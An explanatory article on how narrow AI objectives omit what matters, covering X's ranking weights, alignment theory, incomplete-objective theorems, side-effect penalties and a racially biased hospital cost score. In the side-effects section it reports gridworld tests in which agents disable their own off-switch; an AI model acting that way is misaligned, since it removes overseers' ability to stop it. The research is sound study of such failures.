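# Redirecting narrow AI systems toward goals beyond their original specification

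## What a narrow AI system is and whose goals it serves

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as scoring patients, ranking posts or choosing routes. It optimizes for one measure, or a few added together, and can do very well by that measure without taking anything else into account. Redirecting such a system means changing what it optimizes for after it has been built, by altering its training data, formula, internals, output or legally permitted uses. Companies have tried this on their own products and researchers on other people's, and in one case a court settlement required it.

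A navigation app illustrates most of the vocabulary. A driver enters a destination, a model predicts how long each candidate route will take, and the app offers the quickest. The quantity that engineers train or program a system to predict or maximise is its *objective*. Here it is negative travel time, because less is better. The model learned from records of past trips, and the recorded duration of each trip is the *label*, the outcome a prediction system learns to predict. Travel time is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The driver wants a decent journey, but the app may choose a route with a steep lane and six blind turns because it is forty seconds quicker.

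The people who live on the lane never installed the app, but they get the traffic and nobody compensates them. Economists call this an *externality*, a harm or benefit to people who did not agree to it and whom nobody compensates or charges. The company that builds, runs and controls the app is its *operator*.

### Where the goal sits

Engineers can put the app's goal in several places rather than in a single line of code, and anyone who wants to change it later has to know which places they used.

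The label is the easiest to overlook because it looks like plain data. If an employer trains a hiring model on its managers' past hiring decisions, the model learns to predict whom those managers would hire. If the employer instead used job performance after two years as the label, the same software would learn to predict performance.

Training also needs a number to raise or lower. For a predictor, this is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the loss is small. A loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates produces more cautious arrival times, even with the same trips and labels. A system that learns by trial and error, such as a game player, instead has a *reward*, a score for its actions that training raises.

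Many products make several predictions at once, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Those decisions are called *weights*, a term also used for the internal numbers of a neural network. An operator can then apply rules to the output, such as forbidding routes through a closed road, however much time they save.

### The ranking score

Social media feeds are the best place to see weights at work, because X, formerly Twitter, has published its own. In the documentation for its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a model that predicts, for one user and one post, the probability of each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns those predictions into one number, the *ranking score*:

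score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over all the actions, and posts with higher scores come first. LinkedIn's feed also combines predicted likes, comments, shares and skips by a formula, according to *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024). *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses the weighted sum as its general model of a recommender system.

X published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for a report. The example below applies three of those weights to two invented posts.

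| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: adds | Post B: chance | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.088** | | **0.173** |

Post B wins easily because people tend to reply to posts like it, even though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it.

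Antipov relays a note from X's developers explaining that each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action. Counts of past likes or reports are not part of the sum. Reports have a large negative weight, but they are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so a modest weight would have little effect. Social Media Today instead described the weights as points per action, which would mean that one report cancels 468 likes. This misreading spread so quickly that X's developers added the note the day after the release.

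The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) calls the weights "a judgment made by the platform". Lowering the reply weight in the table from 5 to 1 gives post A a score of 0.048 and post B a score of 0.013, which reverses their order without changing any prediction. X has lowered its own reply weight, from 13.5 in the earlier published formula to 5 in the weights it published in August.

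Such changes are easy to make and frequent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, written about the earlier formula, notes that platforms often tweak their weights. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. The August figures therefore describe the weights only at that time.

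X uses rules as well as scores to choose which posts to show. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which traced a post through the company's 2025 code, found filters for old, already seen and unsafe posts both before and after ranking, and a separate stage that mixes in advertisements. Antipov reports that the August 2026 version multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and counts each further post by the same author for less, down to a quarter. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, which remove the predicted replies from the post's score, though Mick could not confirm that X had turned this removal on.

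A user can give a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, a new goal by typing a request, such as to translate recipes instead of summarising contracts. X's ranker cannot be redirected this way, although X ported its design from Grok-1, an open-source language model by the AI developer xAI. The ranker takes the user's past activity and the candidate posts as inputs and outputs probabilities, so a user has no way to give it a written request for fewer infuriating posts. As of late 2026, general-purpose models do a very wide range of work from written instructions, while narrow predictors like this one still determine the order of the feed.

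### Direct and social alignment

People who write about AI often say that a system should pursue "our" goals, but as Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom*, they usually don't specify who "we" are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two standards. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects.

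Direct alignment can fail at any of three steps. The operator has to identify the goal, then convey it to the system, and the system has to carry it out. In one story, the second step fails when Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night. He means his brother Jonathan, but the call wakes his boss.

Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who builds a résumé-screening program and wants it free of racial bias. He deletes the race column from the training data, but the program uses names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race, and so reproduces the bias in the old data. They class this as a failure of direct alignment, at the step of implementing the goal, because Ted did not get what he wanted. The example also shows that a program's goal is set by what it is trained to predict. If that is whom the firm hired before, deleting a column changes the program's inputs but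 not its goal.

The social network example has two versions. In both, Mark builds a recommender to maximise *engagement*, meaning the clicks, comments, shares and minutes that a platform can count, and it turns out to increase political polarisation. If Mark finds out and carries on, this is a failure of social alignment, because the system did its assigned job but harmed the public. If he is dismayed because he never wanted this, it is a failure of direct alignment, because he defined the system's goal too narrowly. The code and its effect are the same in both versions, and only Mark's attitude to the polarisation differs.

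Social alignment is less demanding than it may sound, because Korinek and Balwit allow some externalities. A firm whose better software takes customers from a rival harms the rival, and most societies allow that. They also don't assume that a society agrees on everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, given a few reasonable-looking conditions, no voting method short of dictatorship always turns individual rankings into one consistent social ranking. Korinek and Balwit instead hold systems to the comparisons on which people broadly agree, such as that saving lives is good, and leave the rest to politics. This is workable, but the standard is weakest where a society is most divided, as with political content on a feed.

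### How a system succeeds and still does harm

An optimiser compares options only by its objective. If the quicker of two routes passes a school, a navigation app picks it because its objective gives the school no weight. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. This shortens waits but also reduces the conversations people used to have there. The paper proposes adding the missing effects to the objective, each with its own penalty or bonus weight. Someone still has to measure each effect and choose its weight, and by default that is the operator.

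Good intentions don't remove the problem, because a provider can misjudge what benefits society. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) consider a provider who sincerely wants to do right by society but has to estimate the benefit to everyone affected. The provider looks at the settings where neither its own gain nor this estimated benefit can rise without lowering the other, and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit. The externality is the difference in true benefit between that setting and the one the provider would have picked had it known the true benefit. If the estimate is perfect, the difference is zero. For one well-behaved class of functions, it grows roughly with the square of the error, so large misjudgements lose disproportionately more benefit than small ones.

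The most likely large error is to leave some people out altogether. A provider knows its users but may know nothing about anyone else. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, a home-rental site could treat every guest fairly and still disrupt the housing of people who live nearby and never visit the site. A theorem also gives conditions under which maximising only part of what matters eventually makes the overall outcome worse.

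Optimising a proxy can fail even the system's users. *Choosing the Right Weights* defines an item's true value as how the user would judge it on reflection, and treats each predicted behaviour as a mixture of that value, the user's biases, statistical noise and the producer's efforts to provoke a reaction. In a study of this gap reported in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 X users on their personal values, then compared the posts in each user's "Following" feed with those in the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people reacting to what offends them and the ranking treating those reactions as interest. If X's goal is to get reactions, the ranking is directly aligned with that goal.

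### Design error or conflict of interest

The harms described so far may result from deliberate choices rather than oversights that a better-informed engineer would fix. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), which shares many of its authors with *POTs*, criticizes AI safety researchers who attribute such harms to wrongly chosen objectives or poor data. It argues that this framing "dismisses the possibility that those design choices may in fact be intentional". An operator who profits from the current objective may not want to change it, and giving that operator a better design method achieves nothing.

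If Uber matched drivers to riders in a way that was perfectly even-handed between groups of drivers, but also tuned the matching to keep wages low, the low wages would be fairly distributed. Waze, the navigation app owned by Google, had no explicit way for people affected by its routes to give feedback unless they used the app. Some operators try to fix a problem but struggle, as the maker of Pokémon Go did when its phone game placed fewer creatures in rural and majority-black areas.

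The paper is a short position piece, and its cases come largely from press reports, plus a lawsuit's allegations against Facebook. They give good reason to think that operators tolerate harms that have no consequences for them, though they don't prove that anyone set out to cause harm. Tolerating harm is enough for the objection, since Mark could carry on without liking polarisation if he cared more about engagement.

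Korinek and Balwit would mostly agree, since they use that Mark as an example themselves. Both papers imply that the remedy depends on how the operator responds to learning of the harm. If the operator is dismayed, the problem is one for engineers, and a better label or a new set of weights may be enough. An operator who gains from the harm needs someone else to give them a reason to give something up. The two kinds of operator can be hard to tell apart in practice, because operators sometimes change their systems without a legal order, as YouTube and Facebook did when they changed what their feeds maximise.

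To apply pressure from outside, Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments, taxes on activities that are harmful in excess, bans on the worst activities, and rules that bind the AI system itself as well as its owner. They note that regulators can establish bias more easily in a lending algorithm than in the separate decisions of many loan officers. Overdorf and colleagues also want regulation and taxation. In the meantime, they suggest, people can tamper with the systems' inputs, among other things. For example, residents of streets that Waze had filled with cars reported road closures and heavy traffic to send the cars elsewhere. Uber drivers switched off their apps together to trigger surge pricing.

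These tactics are appealing because they need no one's permission, but they are crude. The people using them cannot change the label, the loss, the weights or the output rules, and they can shift the burden to others, as when traffic moves to another street or riders pay surge prices.

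## Why maximising part of what matters can make things worse

An objective that leaves something out can still do a lot of good. A navigation app saves its users time, and if only a few of them drive down a residential lane, the people who live there hardly notice. The harm tends to grow as the system gets better at maximising its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mathematically and proves that, when resources are limited, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective can end up doing more harm than good.

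### The model

The model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A function called *utility* turns the levels of all L attributes into one number for how good things are overall. Raising any attribute uses resources, so the robot can't raise them all forever. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

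The human can't write all of this down, so the robot's objective includes only J of the L attributes. The objective rises whenever one of those J attributes rises, and the others don't affect it. The robot changes the world bit by bit, within its resources, until the objective is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles in some final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out is at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the objective, then use the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

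The proof requires only that the attributes compete for the same resources, so it applies even if the robot isn't hostile and the designer isn't foolish. The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, though. If the omitted attributes matter little, people may still be better off than when the robot started.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed. Its designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the model limits the sum of the four attributes' squares to 100. Because the attributes are squared, each further unit of one uses more resources than the last.

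Ad revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality, which Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric tried to capture, is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore settle for the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality as the objective.

The feed starts with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological or random feed might. The paper gives no starting figures, so suppose that A and B are 2, C and D are 6.78, and no attribute can fall below 0. These levels use the whole budget. If the system keeps using all of it and raises A and B together by lowering C and D, the feed passes through the following states.

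| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 3.5 | 6.14 | 7 | 19.29 |
| **5** | **5** | **10** | **20** |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Raising the incomplete objective, A + B, at first increases utility from 17.56 to its highest possible value of 20. Utility then falls while A + B keeps rising, so an operator who watches only A + B sees an improvement at every row. The worst drop comes between the fifth row and the last, where the objective gains 0.58 and utility loses 3.42.

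The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the feed, a small increase in any attribute raises utility by an equal amount. If the attribute is at level s, the increase raises the sum of squares by 2s times that amount. The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is higher for scarcer attributes.

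At the start, revenue and engagement (A and B) each have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.074 for diversity and well-being (C and D), so moving resources from C and D to A and B is worthwhile. At the peak, all four sensitivities are 0.1. When A and B reach 6, their sensitivity has fallen to 0.083 and that of C and D has risen to 0.134. If the system goes past the peak, C and D should therefore replace A and B in the objective.

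### How large the loss can be

Utility in the feed never falls below 14.14. Theorem 2 is about cases with no such lower limit, and it depends on a condition called *compactness*. Loosely, this means that for every level of utility, moving the state far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or takes utility below that level. The condition ignores the floors.

Theorem 2 states that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete objective is potentially ruinous. This means that for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will eventually push utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns can produce compactness. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough that each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its level rises.

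An example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the theorem easier to see. There are two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the objective is x alone. With a floor of 0 for beauty, the system ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. Now lower the floor to −100. The system ends at x = 4.32, and utility is about −95.7. It has given up a hundred units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, because its objective puts no price on beauty. (The feed can't collapse like this. Squaring makes negative levels use up resources too, so the system gains nothing by pushing C or D below 0.)

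Neth uses the same example to argue that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. The example satisfies it, but if the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, and beauty has a floor of 0, the system ends at (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. People are then slightly better off. Theorem 2 shows that the loss would be huge if the floor were low enough, but it can't show that any particular system will cause a loss.

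This doesn't make it a good idea to run the system to the end. At (2, 2) there are spare resources, and a system that used those first would reach (4, 2), with a utility of 6, before it had to cut any beauty. All the harm comes after that point. The same final state is a clear loss if the system starts from (3, 3), where utility is already 6.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a lower limit. With such a function, every state meets a low enough threshold, so the set of states that meet it is unbounded. For example, Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve so that utility always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as the old one did, and maximising x still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness now fails.

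Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the objective can't lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance implies that doing so eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had switched the system on. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, so neither depends on the exact utility numbers.

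The feed meets both conditions. Its best state has all four attributes at 5, so diversity and well-being are above 0. It meets Actual Balance because the best state with diversity at 0 has the other three attributes at 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.32, just below the starting 17.56. Neth's example meets Actual Balance when it starts from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), as it should.

The feed only narrowly satisfies Actual Balance, though. The condition is a sufficient reason to expect harm, but a system can fail it and still do harm. If A and B started at 1.8 instead of 2, utility would start at 17.28 and the condition would fail, because a feed with no diversity could in principle do better. Maximising A + B would still reduce utility to 14.14.

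Whether Actual Balance holds in a real case depends on how things stood before the system was introduced. Neth finds it plausible that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so that removing everything unmeasured would make it worse. The argument doesn't work if the omitted attribute was already at its lowest level. Neth also defends Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a reasonable settlement gives something even to those whom nobody represents. The residents of the lane are similarly unrepresented.

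These conditions also suggest how much a better objective is worth to an operator. In the feed, maximising A + B ends 5.86 below the best possible utility and 3.42 below the utility of leaving the feed alone. By Neth's reckoning, measuring and maximising everything that matters would therefore be worth giving up as much as 5.86 in utility. These results describe the long run, however, and none of the theorems establishes how soon the losses would appear.

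Adding the missing attributes wouldn't be enough, because the weights in a ranking score matter as much as the attributes it includes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. It proves that such an objective can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the one that people like least. If the feed's designers counted revenue ten times as heavily as each of the other three attributes, the system would settle at a utility of 12.8, which is worse than if they had left out diversity and well-being altogether.

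### Why objectives leave things out

The model assumes that designers will omit something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why they do by comparing objectives with contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

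Objectives have gaps for many of the same reasons contracts do. Designers fail to foresee side effects, just as people who draft contracts can't foresee everything, and both engineering and drafting take effort. Some goals don't go into an objective because nobody knows how to make a system learn them, much as some things don't go into a contract because no court could verify them. Designers may also leave a gap because they expect to know more later and plan to revise the objective, as parties to a contract do when they expect to renegotiate. A gap in an objective is therefore often a sensible choice at the time, which makes it important that somebody can revise the objective later.

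One result from this literature is that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, it can be better to reward those tasks less strongly than the employer could, because a strong reward would draw too much effort away from the others. Similarly, the feed's operator could end up nearer the peak by pushing A + B less hard.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe what happens when a contract has a gap and nobody renegotiates it. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward per box. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because vases don't affect its reward. A human worker with the same contract walks round the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the worker's contract with what lawyers call implied terms.

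Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a way to draw on such outside norms. They don't propose writing one community's norms into a machine, since the right answer varies. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, most people would sacrifice the vase. The narrow systems described so far lack this common sense, so their operators have to supply the missing terms.

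### Changing the objective at intervals

Operators can revise an objective, just as the parties to a contract can revise its terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such revisions to their model. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world, then gives the robot a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

Reviews alone don't guarantee that the robot will benefit the human. In the worst case, it destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the human's best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

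Under that assumption, Theorem 3 shows that if the objective includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient change that raises the objective also raises utility, within some distance of the present state. In the feed, those attributes are A and B at the start, and would be C and D if the system overshot the peak.

The guarantee covers only a limited distance, so the system mustn't go further than that between reviews. Suppose A and B each rise by 1 a month. The feed's utility peaks after three months and falls back to its starting level before the end of the fifth. Diversity and well-being run out a few days into the sixth. A quarterly review would catch the feed at its peak, but an annual one would come far too late. A faster system needs more frequent reviews or a limit on its speed.

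The method can also stall, for example when a feed has A, B and C at 3 and D at 8.54. A, B and C tie for the highest sensitivity, so if the objective can include only two attributes, there is no clear choice of which two, and the guarantee no longer holds. Utility is 17.54, well short of 20.

Neth's main objection is that to apply the rule, the human has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, which means measuring every attribute and its effect on utility. But people use an incomplete objective in the first place because they can't measure those things.

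As a more modest approach, Neth suggests running the system on the best available objective, stopping when things get worse, and then looking for a better objective. The operator needs to know only whether life is getting better or worse. Even this can be hard to tell, because harm may show up late or have an unrelated cause. The operator also has to be able to stop the system. Stopping a feed is technically simple, but an operator who earns money from A may not want to.

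In practice, operators revise objectives, as Facebook did with its feed, and researchers have re-weighted the goals of a game-playing agent after training it. The theorem explains why such revisions can help, but operators can't use it to work out which attribute to add if nobody is measuring that attribute.

### Holding everything else still

Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything that its objective doesn't include. If the omitted attributes stay fixed and the objective scores the included ones as the human would, every gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility, so the system can't overshoot.

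This is safe but can be useless. With C and D fixed at 6.78, only 8 of the feed's 100 units of resources remain for A and B. Setting both to 2 is already the best use of those 8 units, so the system can't raise utility above 17.56. Giving up some diversity and well-being could have raised it by 2.44.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by combining both remedies. At each review, the human puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the objective and holds the others fixed. In the feed, this could mean first trading revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5 and raises utility to 18.78. Trading engagement quality against well-being then brings those to 5 as well and raises utility to its maximum of 20. They prove that the procedure converges on the best possible outcome, given compactness and some assumptions about the shapes of the functions.

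The result is neat, but it has the difficulties of both methods. The human has to find the right pair each time, and the robot has to hold constant some attributes that, as Neth points out, we may be unable to measure.

### Penalising side effects

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error, using a reward. Researchers have tried to approximate the instruction "leave everything else alone", without listing everything else, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent changes its surroundings too much. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been otherwise. An agent that breaks a vase can never again reach any situation with that vase intact, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more situations, so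 the penalty is larger.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this from situations to goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

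R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on extra goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less in this total. The sums run over all the extra goals, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

For example, suppose an agent has two extra goals and could still earn 10 on one and 8 on the other if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would cut the 10 to 4 and leave the 8 unchanged. The penalty for pushing the crate would be λ × 6/18, or about 0.22 with Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67.

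The extra goals can be random, because an action that ruins the agent's chances at many arbitrary goals will probably also ruin its chances at the goal its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues think of design as a repeated game in which designers set a reward, watch what happens and correct it. Correcting a factory robot's reward is little help if the robot has already smashed the equipment. The penalty is meant to prevent such damage so that redirecting the agent later is still worthwhile.

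They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that the reward didn't include. The table compares the method with an earlier version of relative reachability and with an agent that had no penalty.

| The agent should avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
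| Disabling its own off-switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because comparing over a single step misses most of a delayed effect.

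Most of the other failures come from the choice of baseline, the state that the penalty compares the present with. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents using either penalty took the sushi off the belt.

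If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, a rescued vase counts as a deviation as long as it stays whole, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives. With this baseline, both penalties passed Krakovna and colleagues' sushi, vase and box tests.

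Even that baseline goes wrong when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

Designers also have to choose between penalising only losses and penalising every change. Penalising only losses gives an agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone, since staying on *increases* what it can do. Penalising every change deals with this, but it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

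Exact relative reachability has to compare every pair of situations, which is manageable in a grid world with a few dozen of them but not in anything much larger. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible situations, using a single extra goal derived from random exploration. It measured side effects as damage to green cell patterns that did not affect the reward.

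In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without it. In an easier task without such cells, it caused 28% of the side effects and again earned more reward. The results were weaker in the other two tasks. The penalty reduced side effects by only about a quarter in one and by 37% in the other, where the agent also earned less reward. When the penalty was made much stricter, the agent stopped moving altogether.

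These are good results for a method that never learns what a green cell is worth, but they fall well short of the theorem's guarantee that omitted attributes don't change at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from overseers and adjusts λ after each observed outcome.

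The penalty needs a "do nothing" option for comparison, which makes it harder to apply to a feed or a hiring model. A feed, for example, has to show its posts in some order. An operator could treat a chronological feed as doing nothing, but that would be another judgement about what the system should preserve.

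## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with several serious long-term illnesses. These patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive and have few places, so health systems buy software that gives every patient a risk score and consider those with the highest scores first. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

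*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores. The paper didn't name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum. The score was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending over the coming year, but the health system used it to find the patients who most needed care.

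### Why developers chose cost

A health system would ideally know which patients would benefit most from the programme. This is hard to estimate because nobody sees how the same patient would do both with and without it. Developers therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need.

Insurance records show what a patient's care cost but not what care the patient will need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize" a patient's needs and says it is available in many data sets without any cleaning. Sick people also cost more on average. The programmes are partly meant to save money, and the hospital in the study had contracts that made it bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms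 by how well they predicted cost.

Cost is the right label for some purposes. Insurers and governments use *risk adjustment* to pay more to health plans whose members are sicker, so they need to predict what those members will cost. Slides from the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) describe risk adjustment as predicting "expected cost from health status". A cost prediction becomes a problem when a hospital uses it to decide which patients need a nurse.

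### What the study found

Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

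The researchers then compared Black and White patients who had the same score and found that their costs the following year were nearly the same. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software only against the costs it was meant to predict would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike.

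Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the gap rather than forecasting what better software would achieve, because the swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which in practice would have to be predicted.

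### How an accurate prediction becomes a poor measure of need

People who have no car, can't easily take time off work or have reason to distrust doctors get less care than equally ill people without those obstacles, so their bills are smaller. Although all the patients in the study had insurance, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

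Software trained on these bills correctly predicts lower costs for such patients. The error comes when the hospital treats a low predicted cost as a low need for care.

In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to the bills of a patient with good access to care and $1,500 to those of a patient with poor access. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,500, the first patient gets in with four conditions, at $8,000, but the second needs five, even if both cost predictions are exactly right.

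A more accurate cost model would therefore reproduce the gap more faithfully. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help either, just as it didn't help Ted's résumé screener. The cost label is also circular, because it records how much care the health system gave people in the past, and the system then uses it to decide who gets more.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method and changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted *avoidable* cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. For each predictor, the table shows what share of each outcome belonged to the 3% of patients it scored highest, in data not used for training. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample.

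| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share. The resulting score predicts total cost somewhat less accurately, but avoidable cost almost as well. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore arguably the wrong label even for a hospital that cared only about savings, since predicting avoidable cost would have identified more of the spending that the programme could prevent.

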